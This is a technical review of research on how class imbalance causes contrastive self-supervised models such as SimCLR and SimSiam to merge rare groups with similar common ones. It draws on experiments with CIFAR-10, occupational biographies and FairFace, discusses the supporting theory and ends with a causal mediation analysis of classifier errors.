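| Truck | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Deer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| Horse | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.07 |

In all six rows, the lowest ratio is for the class that most resembles the rare one. Automobiles and trucks are both road vehicles, deer and horses are both mammals that people photograph against greenery, and airplanes and ships both tend to have blue backgrounds. An airplane doesn't look much like a ship, so the last pair suggests that a shared background may be enough for two classes to merge.

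The ratios between vehicles and animals all stay between 0.97 and 1.01, so the representation space as a whole hasn't shrunk. The reported uncertainties are only about 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. This is good evidence that making a class rare moves it closer specifically to similar classes.

The merging is partial, though. A ratio of 0.78 means that the average distance fell by 22%. A classifier trained on balanced labels could still tell most automobiles from trucks, and the share of automobiles it mistook for trucks was only about 6 percentage points higher than after balanced pretraining. Maity and colleagues describe the representations as collapsing and illustrate this with a two-dimensional plot in which the rare automobiles cluster with the trucks. But they drew the plot with t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances.

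When automobiles were rare, they moved closer to ships (0.91) and airplanes (0.94) as well as to trucks, so they seem to have drifted towards vehicles in general, and furthest towards trucks. The size of the effect also depends on which class in a pair is rare, and it isn't clear why. Horses moved 15% closer to deer when horses were rare, but deer moved only 5% closer to horses when deer were rare, even though both classes had lost the same number of images.

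SimSiam gave similar results, although from only three repetitions. The ratios were 0.83 and 0.88 for automobiles and trucks, 0.88 for airplanes and ships, and 0.83 for deer and horses. SimSiam doesn't use negative pairs, so the merging doesn't depend on them.

### Women's and men's biographies

The biographies come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They cover 28 occupations, from professor, the most common, to rapper, the least common. The pronouns in each biography indicate the person's gender. Maity and colleagues trained BERT on most of the biographies with SimCSE's loss and kept a quarter for measuring distances.

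They had no balanced model for comparison here, so they compared distances within the one model. Suppose g is the rarer gender in occupation l, and g′ is the other gender. The gender version of the ratio is

$$\mathrm{GRH}(l, m) = \frac{D(l_g, m_g)}{D(l_g, l_{g'})}$$

For female attorneys and paralegals, the ratio is the average distance between female attorneys and female paralegals divided by the average distance between female attorneys and male attorneys. A ratio below 1 means that female attorneys are closer, on average, to female paralegals than to male attorneys.

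The ratio was 0.94 for female attorneys and paralegals, 0.95 for female surgeons and dentists, 0.95 for female architects and interior designers, 0.96 for female chiropractors and personal trainers, 0.96 for male physicians and surgeons, and 0.97 for male nurses and dentists.

### Merging as stereotyping

Maity and colleagues regard merging as a form of stereotyping, because the model lumps members of a rare group together with a similar, larger one. A person who has met few female attorneys might similarly assume that any woman in a law firm is a paralegal.

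In the strongest form of the argument, merging happens before anyone has chosen a task or written a label, so it can affect every product that uses the representation. It is systematic, because rare groups move towards the groups they most resemble, which are often the ones people already confuse them with. It is also hard to avoid, because developers value self-supervised learning for working on uncurated data. The effect appeared with two image methods, and a theorem that Maity and colleagues prove about an idealised contrastive loss predicts it.

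Some uses of a representation also have no later stage, such as a classifier, that could correct its errors. For example, a recruiter might search a database for people whose biographies resemble that of a successful female attorney. If the search ranks people by the distance between their vectors, it could place female paralegals above male attorneys.

The biographies only partly fit this interpretation. About 38% of the attorneys are women, compared with about 85% of the paralegals, so placing female attorneys near female paralegals matches a familiar stereotype about women in law. Placing female architects near female interior designers also matches a stereotype, since most of the interior designers are women. But most of the dentists and surgeons are men, so a female surgeon's vector that is close to those of female dentists hasn't moved towards an occupation that people associate with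 women.

Rare classes in CIFAR-10 lost some of their separation from similar classes, but they didn't become more uniform. Ships moved 15% further from one another when they were rare, and automobiles 4% further. One possible reason is that the model places some of the rare ships near airplanes and others near different vehicles. These results fit stereotyping better if it means blurring a group with similar ones. The slides define it as a simplified representation of a varied group, which would suggest that members of the rare group come to look alike.

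### The missing supervised model and the effect of scarcity

These experiments don't include a supervised model, so they can't show whether contrastive training amplifies imbalances more than supervised training does. Contrastive training would be the safer choice if a supervised ResNet-34 trained on the same data had a ratio of 0.60 for automobiles and trucks, but the more harmful one if that ratio were 0.95. This comparison would be easy to run on CIFAR-10, since the dataset has labels and the same formula would work for both models.

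Supervised models may merge classes as well. Theorists had already shown that extreme imbalance can make all the rare classes in a supervised classifier end up at a single point, a result called minority collapse. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that this also happens in contrastive learning when there is one very common class and several equally rare ones. However, minority collapse brings rare classes together with each other rather than moving one rare class towards a common one.

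The CIFAR-10 experiment also leaves open whether automobiles merged with trucks because they were a small share of the data or because there were so few of them. Cutting a class from 5,000 images to 50 changes both. Fifty photographs show automobiles in only a few shapes, colours and angles, so a network may be unable to learn from them what separates a new automobile from a truck, no matter how many trucks there are. Liu and colleagues' finding that SimSiam overfits rare examples is consistent with this. Maity and colleagues also ran a version that kept 5% of the class, or 250 images, but that changes both too.

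For large datasets, it matters a lot whether small groups get merged because they have too few examples or because they make up too small a share of the data. A group that makes up 0.1% of a billion images still has a million examples, so it is probably safe if merging depends on the number of examples. If merging depends on share, collecting more data with the same mix won't help.

Theory gives some reason to suspect that a group's small share of the data, rather than its small number of examples, causes the merging. Maity and colleagues' theorem assumes unlimited data, yet it still predicts that similar groups merge. One could test this by keeping 500 automobile images and varying every other class between 500 and 5,000 images. If automobiles moved closer to trucks as the other classes grew, their small share would be the likely cause. If the distance stayed the same, scarcity would better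 explain the original result.

### Problems with the biography experiment

The evidence from biographies is weaker because it doesn't show that imbalance caused the distances. In CIFAR-10, Maity and colleagues changed the number of automobiles and the distances changed. With the biographies, they trained one model on one dataset and found that some groups were close together. Attorneys and paralegals may be close because their biographies are similar, since they work in the same offices on the same cases.

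Maity and colleagues consider it infeasible to create a balanced version of the dataset. That may be true for all 28 occupations at once, but balancing a single occupation looks feasible. Attorneys account for 8.3% of the biographies, or about 33,000, of which roughly 12,600 are of women. Removing about 8,000 male attorneys would equalise the genders. Training SimCSE on both the original and the balanced data would give a comparison much like the one in CIFAR-10.

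It is also unclear how much contrastive training contributed, because Maity and colleagues don't report distances for BERT before that training. They tried several settings and chose a single pass through the training biographies at the lowest of three learning rates, which may have left much of BERT's original arrangement in place. They chose these settings because they gave the best predictions of people's occupations. That criterion should favour representations that keep occupations apart, so it probably didn't create the effect.

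Another problem is that 28 occupations give 756 ratios between different occupations, so some will be below 1 even if nothing is wrong. The slides show 90 of these ratios, for ten occupations, and 14 are below 1, most of them between 0.96 and 0.99. With only one training run, it's impossible to know how much a ratio of 0.94 would vary from run to run.

Still, chance can't easily explain why so many of the low ratios are for closely related occupations. But male models, female journalists and male teachers have ratios below 1 with many different occupations, so their ratios may reflect something other than merging with a similar group. For instance, male and female models may have quite different kinds of biography, which would increase the denominator and lower all of their ratios.

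The low ratios aren't most common among the rarest groups, as they should be if rarity caused them. Rappers are about 0.4% of the biographies and at least 85% of them are men, so the dataset has at most about 240 female rappers. Yet their ratios with the other nine occupations in the slides are all above 1, and the lowest, with DJs, is 1.01. Female professors, who belong to the most common occupation, have three ratios of 0.98. Rappers' biographies may be too unlike those of any other group to merge with them, but that would mean similarity matters much more than rarity in this dataset.

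In the attorney result, the larger group seems to have merged into the smaller one, since there are about 12,600 female attorneys and only about 1,400 female paralegals. But the distance between two groups doesn't show which of them moved. The result would fit the CIFAR-10 results better if paralegals, a rare occupation, had moved towards attorneys, a similar but common one. That would still be merging, but mainly paralegals would lose what distinguishes them.

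Female attorneys are on average about as close to female paralegals (0.94) as they are to each other (0.95). Complete merging could explain this, but so could very uniform paralegal biographies, because the average cosine distance to a tightly clustered group tends to be small.

### Similar groups in FairFace

A more recent experiment on faces shows how similar groups can overlap even when the data are fairly balanced. *Interpretable Kernel Representation Learning at Scale* (Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues, 2025) presents a self-supervised method whose representations can be traced back to training images. The method selects a small set of these images, called landmarks, and calculates the representation of any new image from its similarity to each landmark. A landmark strongly influences a new image's representation if the two images are similar and training has given the landmark a large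 weight.

They applied this to FairFace, a collection of face photographs labeled with seven racial or ethnic groups, and calculated what share of the influence on each group's faces came from each group's landmarks. For Black faces, 77% came from Black landmarks. For Indian faces, only 30% came from Indian landmarks, while 23% came from Middle Eastern ones and 22% from Latino ones. East Asian landmarks accounted for 33% of the influence on Southeast Asian faces, and White landmarks for 31% of the influence on Middle Eastern faces.

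This looks like the merging in CIFAR-10, but imbalance is unlikely to be the main reason. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built the *FairFace* dataset to balance the seven groups, though the balance isn't perfect. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives training-set counts of 16,527 for White faces, the largest group, and 9,216 for Middle Eastern faces, the smallest. The ratio is about 1.8 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

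Group size also doesn't predict which groups overlap. There are almost as many Black faces (12,233) as Indian faces (12,319), but Black faces drew 77% of their influence from their own landmarks, and Indian faces drew only 30%. Indian faces drew another 23% from Middle Eastern landmarks, although the Middle Eastern group is smaller. East Asian faces outnumber Southeast Asian faces by only 14%. An explanation based on imbalance fits only one case, the influence of White landmarks on Middle Eastern faces, since those are the largest and smallest groups. Even there, White faces are 19% of the training set but accounted for 31% of the influence, well above what their numbers alone would suggest.

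Resemblance between groups explains the pattern better. Kärkkäinen and Joo say that Southeast Asian faces share similarities with East Asian ones, and Middle Eastern faces with White ones. The labels may add to the overlap, because online workers assigned them by looking at each photograph, and a face that workers find hard to classify may also be near the boundary between groups in the representation.

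The audit is also only loosely about contrastive learning. The method works with several self-supervised losses, and Zarvandi and colleagues don't name the one they used for FairFace. They calculated the similarities between images with a pretrained ResNet-34 but don't say how it was pretrained. Kärkkäinen and Joo's classifier, which learned from the race labels, is also a ResNet-34. If Zarvandi and colleagues used that network or one like it, some of the overlap could come from supervised training.

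The audit therefore can't show that imbalance merges groups, but it does show why a balanced model is needed as a reference. Automobiles and trucks are probably fairly close even in a balanced CIFAR-10 model, and the representation harm ratio corrects for this by dividing by their distance in that model. The biography ratios and the FairFace percentages have no such correction. Age might be more useful than race for testing the effect of imbalance on FairFace, because AlDahoul and colleagues count 44,848 training faces aged 20 to 39 and only 3,621 aged 60 or over.

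## Whether the contrastive loss itself causes the merging

Maity and colleagues argue that contrastive learning itself causes the merging, rather than CIFAR-10 or the network they used. To support this, they leave out the network and work out where the loss alone would place each group. Other theorists have analysed similar losses under different assumptions and reached different conclusions about which groups merge. Much of the disagreement is about what brings photographs of two different automobiles together, because SimCLR's loss only matches two views of the same photograph.

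### The block model

Without a network, each example's vector can be anywhere on a sphere of radius 1, whatever the example looks like. Examples then differ only in which other examples they form positive pairs with. Maity and colleagues generate these pairs with a stochastic block model, a standard model of random graphs. Each example belongs to block k with probability π_k, and an example in block k is linked to an example in block m with probability α_km. Each block represents a group, such as automobiles. A link means that two examples are views of the same image or of similar ones. The loss pulls each example towards the examples it is linked to and pushes it away from examples in general.

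They prove that as the number of examples grows without limit, all the examples in a block end up with the same vector. If h_k is the vector for block k and τ is the temperature, these vectors minimise

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k} \pi_k \, \frac{\sum_m \pi_m \alpha_{km}\, h_k^\top h_m}{\sum_m \pi_m \alpha_{km}} \;+\; \sum_k \pi_k \log \sum_m \pi_m \, e^{h_k^\top h_m/\tau}$$

The part before the plus sign is the pull, which lowers the loss when linked blocks have similar vectors. The part after it is the push, which raises the loss when any two blocks have similar vectors. Both parts weight each block by its share of the data.

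The theorem establishes that each block shrinks to a point, but not how far apart the points are. The claim that similar groups merge comes from solving the objective numerically.

It helps to picture three blocks: automobiles (1), trucks (2) and frogs (3). Automobiles and trucks have some links with each other, and frogs have none with either. An automobile's partners are therefore automobiles or trucks, and the proportion that are trucks is

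$$\frac{\pi_2\alpha_{12}}{\pi_1\alpha_{11} + \pi_2\alpha_{12}}$$

Suppose α₁₁ is 0.9 and α₁₂ is 0.4. If the three groups are the same size, the proportion is 0.4/1.3, or about 31%. If automobiles make up 1% of the data and trucks 49.5%, the proportion is 0.198/0.207, or about 96%. Nearly all of an automobile's pull now comes from trucks because there are so few other automobiles, even though automobiles and trucks are no more alike than before.

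The pull alone doesn't determine where automobiles end up, because trucks also become a larger share of the examples that push automobiles away. If α₁₂ were only 0.1, trucks would still supply 85% of the pull on a rare automobile, yet Maity and colleagues find no complete merging with links that weak.

### How close the groups get

In a simulation with three blocks, Maity and colleagues cut one block from 64 examples to 16 and then to 4. Its average cosine similarity with the block it was linked to rose from 0.52 to 0.70 and then to 0.83. The similarity between the two larger blocks, which were not linked to each other, fell from −0.87 to −1.

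The paper reports harm ratios of 0.48 and 0.35 for this simulation, but only 0.35 matches the cosine distances. The distance fell from 0.48 in the balanced simulation to 0.30 and then to 0.17, which gives ratios of about 0.63 and 0.35. The reported ratio of 0.48 equals the balanced distance, so it may be a copying mistake. With a ratio of 0.63, the milder imbalance does a good deal less damage than the paper implies.

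Maity and colleagues also solved the limiting objective for a range of group sizes. When α₁₂ was 0.4, the rare block and its neighbour had identical vectors once the rare block's share fell below 2⁻⁶, or about 1.6%. When α₁₂ was 0.1, the two blocks didn't merge at any share. Maity and colleagues connect this result to dogs, the CIFAR-10 class with the fewest extra classification errors when it was rare. They describe dogs as arguably disconnected from the other classes, which is strange because CIFAR-10 also has a class for cats, which look similar.

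The paper also reports that, with α₁₂ at 0.1, the cosine is negative when the rare block is very small. This is hard to reconcile with the objective. By that point trucks and frogs are equally common and point in opposite directions, so their pushes on an automobile halfway between them cancel out. Even a weak pull towards trucks should then make the cosine positive.

How far the groups merge also depends heavily on the temperature. The table below gives solutions of the objective for the illustrative values above, with α₂₂ also set to 0.9. It compares three groups of equal size with the limit in which the share of automobiles approaches zero.

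| Temperature | Automobile–truck cosine, equal groups | Automobile–truck cosine, automobiles vanishingly rare | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

At a temperature of 1, the groups almost merge. At 0.1, imbalance makes no difference, although automobiles and trucks are close together whether or not the data are balanced.

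This is because, at a low temperature, small differences in cosine can represent large differences in how often groups are linked. The vectors can then match the link probabilities almost perfectly, so group sizes don't affect the solution. At a high temperature, even opposite vectors aren't far enough apart to represent groups that are never linked, such as trucks and frogs. The best arrangement is then a compromise determined by the common groups, because the loss weights groups by size. Trucks and frogs end up at opposite ends of the sphere, with the few automobiles most of the way toward the trucks' end.

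Complete merging needs even more special conditions. In the limit of a vanishingly rare group, it happens only if

$$\frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{22}} \ge 2\tanh(1/\tau) - 1$$

For trucks and automobiles to merge completely at a temperature of 1, trucks must be linked to automobiles at least 52% as often as to each other. The threshold rises to 93% at a temperature of 0.5 and to practically 100% at 0.1. The illustrative values give 44%, which is too low for complete merging at any of these temperatures.

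The block model therefore explains partial merging better than it explains collapse, and the CIFAR-10 experiments measured partial merging. The link probabilities are invented, so it is a coincidence that the ratio of 0.72 in the table is close to the 0.78 measured for automobiles and trucks. Repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment at several temperatures would be a better test. If the loss causes the merging in the way the block model describes, a low enough temperature should nearly remove it.

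A deeper problem with using this model to attribute the merging to the loss is that its links include part of the network's behaviour, which the model was supposed to leave out. SimCLR never treats an automobile and a truck as a positive pair, so α₁₂ would be zero if links represented only SimCLR's positive pairs. Maity and colleagues also allow links between similar images, which is reasonable because a tight crop of an automobile's wheel can look just like a crop of a truck's. But two similar crops get similar vectors only because a network processes them in the same way.

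### When positive pairs always share a class

In *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues also let the vectors sit anywhere, but they assume that both members of a positive pair always belong to the same class. For an example x with a positive partner x⁺ and k negatives, the main loss they study is

$$\log\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{\,f(x)^\top f(x_i^-) \,-\, f(x)^\top f(x^+)}\Big)$$

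It has no temperature setting, which amounts to a temperature of 1. As in the block model, each class shrinks to a single point.

Their theorem on minority collapse applies when there is one common class and at least two equally rare ones. Once the common class is large enough, the rare classes all end up directly opposite it, as far away as possible. That is nearly the reverse of what happened to automobiles in CIFAR-10.

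Nguyen and colleagues give two thresholds for the common class's share of the data, above which collapse is certain. The threshold is 0.9292 when the negatives come from the whole dataset, as in SimCLR, and 0.9438 when they come only from other classes, as in some versions of supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to choose its pairs. These are sufficient conditions, so collapse can also happen at lower shares. Both thresholds are meant to hold for any number of classes and negatives.

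The proof of the 0.9292 threshold seems to contain a mistake. It relies on at least half of the negatives coming from rare classes at least half of the time, which is false when the common class supplies 93% of the examples. The conclusion is probably still right, because with a very large number of negatives one can solve for the threshold directly, and it is about 0.90 regardless of the number of classes.

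Their experiment supports this. They trained a ResNet-50 with two-dimensional outputs on 2,700 images from one CIFAR-10 class and 150 from each of two others, so the common class made up 90% of the data. The two rare classes ended up at practically the same point, opposite the common one. With 1,500, 750 and 750 images, the rare classes stayed apart but were closer together than balanced classes would be. The cosine between them was −0.05 or −0.21, depending on how the negatives were chosen, compared with −0.5 for three balanced classes.

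Adding a temperature of 0.5 to the direct calculation raises the threshold from 0.90 to about 0.986. At 0.1, complete minority collapse would require the rare classes together to supply fewer than two examples in a billion. Such a collapse is therefore unlikely in a contrastive model trained at a low temperature, however long-tailed its data are.

They also prove that if two classes are the same size, every other class is equally far from both. When automobiles are the only rare class in CIFAR-10, the other nine classes are all the same size, so automobiles should be exactly as close to frogs as to trucks. But in the measurements, automobiles moved much closer to trucks and no closer to deer or horses. A contrastive loss whose positive pairs stay within a class can therefore distort the arrangement of classes, but it can't by itself make a rare class move towards the one it resembles. That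 requires information about resemblance, which has to come from links between classes or from the network.

The theory also probably doesn't describe unlabelled training, even though Nguyen and colleagues present one version of it as unsupervised. In their experiments, an image's positive partners are all the images in the batch with the same label, and only the choice of negatives ignores the labels.

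This matters because the results don't carry over to SimCLR's pairs, which are two views of the same photograph. Take two equally common classes and one negative per example. If each class sits at its own point and the points are opposite each other, the loss above averages 0.41. If every photograph has its own vector, roughly perpendicular to all the others, the loss is about 0.31. Spreading the photographs out lowers the loss because a photograph's negatives include others from its own class. So when vectors can be placed freely and the pairs are SimCLR's, the loss doesn't favor placing automobiles near other automobiles, let alone near trucks.

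The form of the output layer can matter as much as the loss. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the outputs can't be negative, and there are at least as many dimensions as classes, the best arrangement puts all the classes at right angles to each other, however imbalanced the data are. Many networks already use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, and applying it to the final layer would keep the outputs from being negative. If such a small change removes the effect of imbalance from the best solution, the loss can't be the whole cause of the merging.

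Jeong, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data*, trace part of the problem to the loss itself. They study supervised contrastive learning, including a version that already balances the push from each class. Both versions place the classes at equal and maximal angles, a shape known as a regular simplex, when the data is balanced but not when it is imbalanced. The cause is the last step of the calculation, which adds up the losses of all the examples. A class with 1,000 examples therefore counts 1,000 times and a class with one example counts once, even if each example's own loss is balanced. Also weighting the classes equally in that sum makes the regular simplex the best solution again.

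Their analysis may also explain a CIFAR-10 result that the block model can't. The theorem about blocks predicts that all examples in a group get the same vector, but ships moved 15% further apart when they were rare. In the losses that Jeong and colleagues study, the penalty for spread within a class is roughly proportional to the size of the class, so a rare class would contract less than a common one during training. SimCLR has no labels and so no explicit penalty of this kind, but its loss is also a sum over examples.

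### Minority collapse in supervised classifiers

Ordinary supervised training counts examples in the same way, and rare classes merge there too. Fang, He and colleagues named this "minority collapse" in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021). Their model keeps only the last layer of a classifier, which has one weight vector for each class, and treats its input features as vectors that can be optimized directly. A limit on the total size of the weights and features stands in for weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

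They divide the classes into a common group and a rare group, with all classes in a group the same size. As the common classes grow relative to the rare ones, the angles between the rare classes' weight vectors shrink. In their numerical solutions, these angles reach zero at a finite imbalance. For any given image, the classifier then assigns the same probability to every rare class, so it can only guess among them. Their theorem proves only that the angles approach zero as the imbalance goes to infinity.

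Real networks behaved as the model predicted. Fang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They tried three, five and seven common classes out of ten. In every case, the angles between the rare classes' weight vectors fell to zero once the imbalance was large enough.

An experiment by Fang and colleagues helps to separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of being a small share of the data. They fixed each rare class at five or six images and varied only the size of the common classes. Accuracy on the rare classes was worse when the common classes were 1,000 times larger. In supervised classifiers, therefore, reducing a class's share of the data can lower accuracy even when its number of examples stays the same. SimCLR would need an equivalent test to establish whether the same is true there, but the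 result makes it harder to attribute the merging of automobiles and trucks to scarcity alone.

The contrastive experiments on CIFAR-10 could not have shown minority collapse, because Maity and colleagues made only one class rare at a time. Making automobiles and frogs rare together would help show whether minority collapse or resemblance dominates, because minority collapse should move the two classes towards each other, while resemblance should still move automobiles towards trucks. Real long-tailed data have many rare classes, some of them similar to common ones, so both effects could occur at once.

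### How training favours common features

All of these results describe the best possible solution, but not how training reaches it. Liao and colleagues study the training process in their simplified transformer. In their model, each input is a noisy mixture of a few of d possible features, and some features appear more often than others. The two inputs in a positive pair contain the same features.

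Training goes through three stages. First, each neuron's weights grow along the feature directions, faster for common features, and shrink in all other directions. Next, a few "lucky" neurons each come to specialise in a single feature, while ordinary neurons respond to several. Finally, the weights settle, and rare features end up with small weights and few specialised neurons. Imbalance also makes the ordinary neurons mix more features together.

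The formulas suggest how severe this could be. If m is the number of neurons, the guaranteed number of specialists for each feature is of order

$$m \cdot d^{-(\epsilon_{\max}/\epsilon_{\min})^2}$$

where ε_max and ε_min are the frequencies of the most common and rarest features. With 100 features of equal frequency, that is about one neuron in 100. If the rarest feature is half as common as the most common one, it is one in 100 million. The limit on how many features a neuron may mix rises from about 1 to about 32. These are bounds that ignore constant factors, and the true number of specialists could be far higher than the guaranteed minimum. They show the direction of the effect much better than its size.

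Liao and colleagues use their results mainly to explain why pruning small weights can help, and they don't model groups or the distances between them. But their account suggests how merging could happen without any links between automobiles and trucks. When automobiles are rare, wheels remain common because trucks have them too, but features unique to automobiles become rare, so the network learns them weakly.

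As a rough illustration, suppose that an automobile's vector has one component for wheels and one for automobile shape, while a truck's has one for wheels and one for truck shape. If all the components have strength 1, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.5. If the automobile-shape component falls to 0.1, the cosine rises to 0.70. The rare class, automobiles, moves towards trucks because the two share a feature, and not towards frogs.

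Weak learning of rare features seems a more natural explanation of the CIFAR-10 results than the block model, since resemblance comes from the content of the images. It also fits the biographies of female surgeons, but only if some features are specific to female surgeons. The words about surgery and the words about women are each fairly common, so without such features weak learning can't explain why female surgeons would move towards female dentists.

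The model covers only one simplified architecture, and it assumes that features occur independently, which wheels and headlights don't.

### What the network contributes

Several theorists doubt that the loss alone reveals much about contrastive representations. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) argues that theory has to include the network's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to find some solutions more easily than others. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) shows that a network with limited capacity recovers the clusters in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. A model with free vectors can't reproduce this, because it has no architecture.

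*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) examines the distances between images, which matter most for merging. It assumes that a few hidden factors generate each image. A contrastive model recovers the true distances in terms of those factors if the positive pairs can vary every factor and cover the whole space of possibilities, and if the distribution of the factors meets certain assumptions. If the pairs hold some factors fixed, an arrangement that distorts the distances can have a lower loss than any that preserves them.

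SimCLR's pairs hold some factors fixed, since cropping and recolouring a photograph never turns an automobile into a truck. By this argument, the loss doesn't determine the right distance between automobiles and trucks even when the data are balanced, so the network's inductive bias has to determine it instead. Zaliaduonis and colleagues correct the loss for the missing variation and find that faithful arrangements then become possible solutions, but not the only ones. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the architecture mattering more when the pairs vary less.

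All this allows for a simpler explanation of merging, in which the loss fails to separate groups rather than pulling them together. An image network tends to give similar pictures similar vectors before it has learned much about them, so training has to separate automobiles from trucks. In a model with free vectors, trucks push each automobile away at full strength, however few automobiles there are. In a real network, all the images share the same weights, and 50 automobiles have little influence on weights that 45,000 other images also affect, so training would leave the automobiles near the trucks.

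This account is inferred rather than proved, but unlike the block model, it could also apply to SimSiam. SimSiam's loss has no counterpart to the push in the block model's objective, yet Maity and colleagues measured about as much merging with SimSiam as with SimCLR. Their theory therefore can't explain the SimSiam results, which are half of their image results.

Theories of SimSiam exist, but they address other questions. *Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021) explains how SimSiam and the related method BYOL avoid giving every image the same vector, and finds that the small prediction network is essential. Its analysis represents the data by averages over the whole dataset, so a rare group would have little effect, though the paper doesn't consider groups. *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that its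 theory doesn't directly show whether methods like SimSiam push classes apart, because their losses contain no term for doing so. In its experiments, however, SimSiam did push classes apart as training went on. If SimSiam separates classes indirectly, imbalance could weaken that separation too, but neither paper proves that it does.

Theorems about the loss also describe only the outputs of SimCLR's projection head, but people reuse the representation beneath it. Groups that merge completely at the output could still be distinct in that representation.

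### Whether any theorem predicts relative amplification

None of these theorems shows that imbalance harms a contrastive model more than a supervised model trained on the same data. The theories of Maity, Liao and their colleagues don't include a supervised model. Fang and colleagues prove minority collapse for supervised classifiers, and Nguyen and colleagues prove it for contrastive learning, but their thresholds aren't comparable because the supervised one depends on how tightly weight decay limits the network and the contrastive one depends on the temperature. The only theorem that compares the two kinds of training on the same imbalanced data is the toy result of Liu and colleagues, which favours self-supervised training.

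One could argue for relative amplification by comparing the block model with the supervised model of Fang and colleagues. In the block model, a rare group moves towards a similar common one. In the supervised model, automobiles and trucks have different labels, and nothing draws automobiles towards trucks more than towards frogs. In theory, then, labels prevent the kind of merging that contrastive learning produces.

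But the comparison is unfair, because only the block model includes information about which groups are similar. The apparent advantage of labels comes from leaving that information out of the supervised model. A real supervised network also processes automobiles and trucks with the same weights, and may also separate them poorly when automobiles are rare.

A fair theorem would have to assume the same inputs for contrastive and supervised training, with some features that two groups share and others that distinguish them, and compare the distances between the groups. The feature model of Liao and colleagues would be a sensible starting point. Labels that separate automobiles from trucks directly reward a supervised network for learning the distinguishing features, which could keep the groups further apart. However, most labels still belong to common classes, and the features that identify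 automobiles could be too rare to learn well. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how rare the group is and on how many of its distinguishing features also appear elsewhere in the data.

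## How much of the harm comes from the representation and how much from the classifier

For most users, a loss of distance between two groups matters only if it leads to mistakes. When a classifier labels automobiles as trucks, the cause could be the pretrained encoder, the labelled images used to train the classifier, or both. Maity and colleagues tried to separate these causes with causal mediation analysis, a method used in psychology and epidemiology to work out how a treatment has its effect.

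### Splitting an effect in two

Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, explain the method with an imaginary programme that prepares high school students for college. The programme is the treatment, and college readiness, scored from 0 to 10, is the outcome. The programme may work partly by raising students' self-awareness, which is the mediator.

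A student called Bo would score 4 without the programme and 9 with it, so the total effect is 5 points. Suppose Bo took the programme but kept the low self-awareness of someone who hadn't, and scored 7. The programme then has a direct effect of 3 points (from 4 to 7) and an indirect effect of 2 points through self-awareness (from 7 to 9).

Nobody can observe Bo in that in-between state. Pearl (2013, first published in 2001) explains in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, using a medical example, that this would require knowing how the same patient behaves both with and without treatment. Neural networks don't have this problem because a researcher can attach any classifier to any encoder and measure the result.

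In Maity and colleagues' analysis, the treatment is cutting one class to 1% of its images, the mediator is the pretrained representation, and the outcome is how often a classifier gets that class wrong. The indirect effect is the harm that passes through pretraining, and the direct effect is the harm from also cutting the class in the labelled data.

### Three classifiers for CIFAR-10

Maity and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a random 75% of the CIFAR-10 test images and measured errors on the remaining 25%. That gives the classifier about 750 labelled images of each class, or only 7 or 8 of a class that they cut to 1%. They compared three combinations:

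| Classifier | Images that pretrained the encoder | Labelled images that trained the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A | Balanced | Balanced |
| B | One class cut to 1% | Balanced |
| C | One class cut to 1% | The same class cut to 1% |

If P is the share of automobiles that a classifier labels as trucks, the effects are

$$\underbrace{P_C - P_A}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{P_B - P_A}_{\text{indirect}} \;+\; \underbrace{P_C - P_B}_{\text{direct}}$$

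With SimCLR, the total effect was 0.798, so classifier C labelled automobiles as trucks about 80 percentage points more often than A did. The indirect effect was 0.062, so by this calculation less than 8% of the extra confusion came through pretraining, and the other 73.6 points came from the classifier's imbalanced labels. A classifier trained on about 100 labelled trucks for every automobile can call nearly every road vehicle a truck and still make few mistakes in training.

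But balanced labels didn't remove the harm. The table below shows how many percentage points of accuracy each class lost when Maity and colleagues cut that class in pretraining only (the difference between A and B). It also shows how many of the extra errors went to the most similar class, again in percentage points. The figures come from their slides, which label them simply "allocation harm" and leave out the much larger total effects.

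| Class cut in pretraining | Accuracy lost | Similar class | Extra errors towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 9.1 | Ship | 3.2 |
| Ship | 11.8 | Airplane | 5.6 |
| Automobile | 9.5 | Truck | 6.2 |
| Truck | 7.9 | Automobile | 4.5 |
| Deer | 15.5 | Horse | 5.5 |
| Horse | 12.8 | Deer | 5.6 |

A loss of 15.5 points means the classifier gets about one more deer in six wrong, even though it trained on as many labelled deer as any other animal. Maity and colleagues conclude that fully removing the classification harm also requires fixing the representation. That is fair for a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, although fine-tuning the encoder might repair some of the damage.

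SimSiam's indirect effects, again from only three repetitions, were larger for the vehicles. They were 14.5 points in one direction and 6.1 in the other between automobiles and trucks, 11.1 and 7.2 between airplanes and ships, and 7.5 and 3.9 between deer and horses. Summed over both directions, the extra confusion was about twice SimCLR's for the vehicle pairs and about the same as SimCLR's for deer and horses.

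### Merging is only part of the mediator

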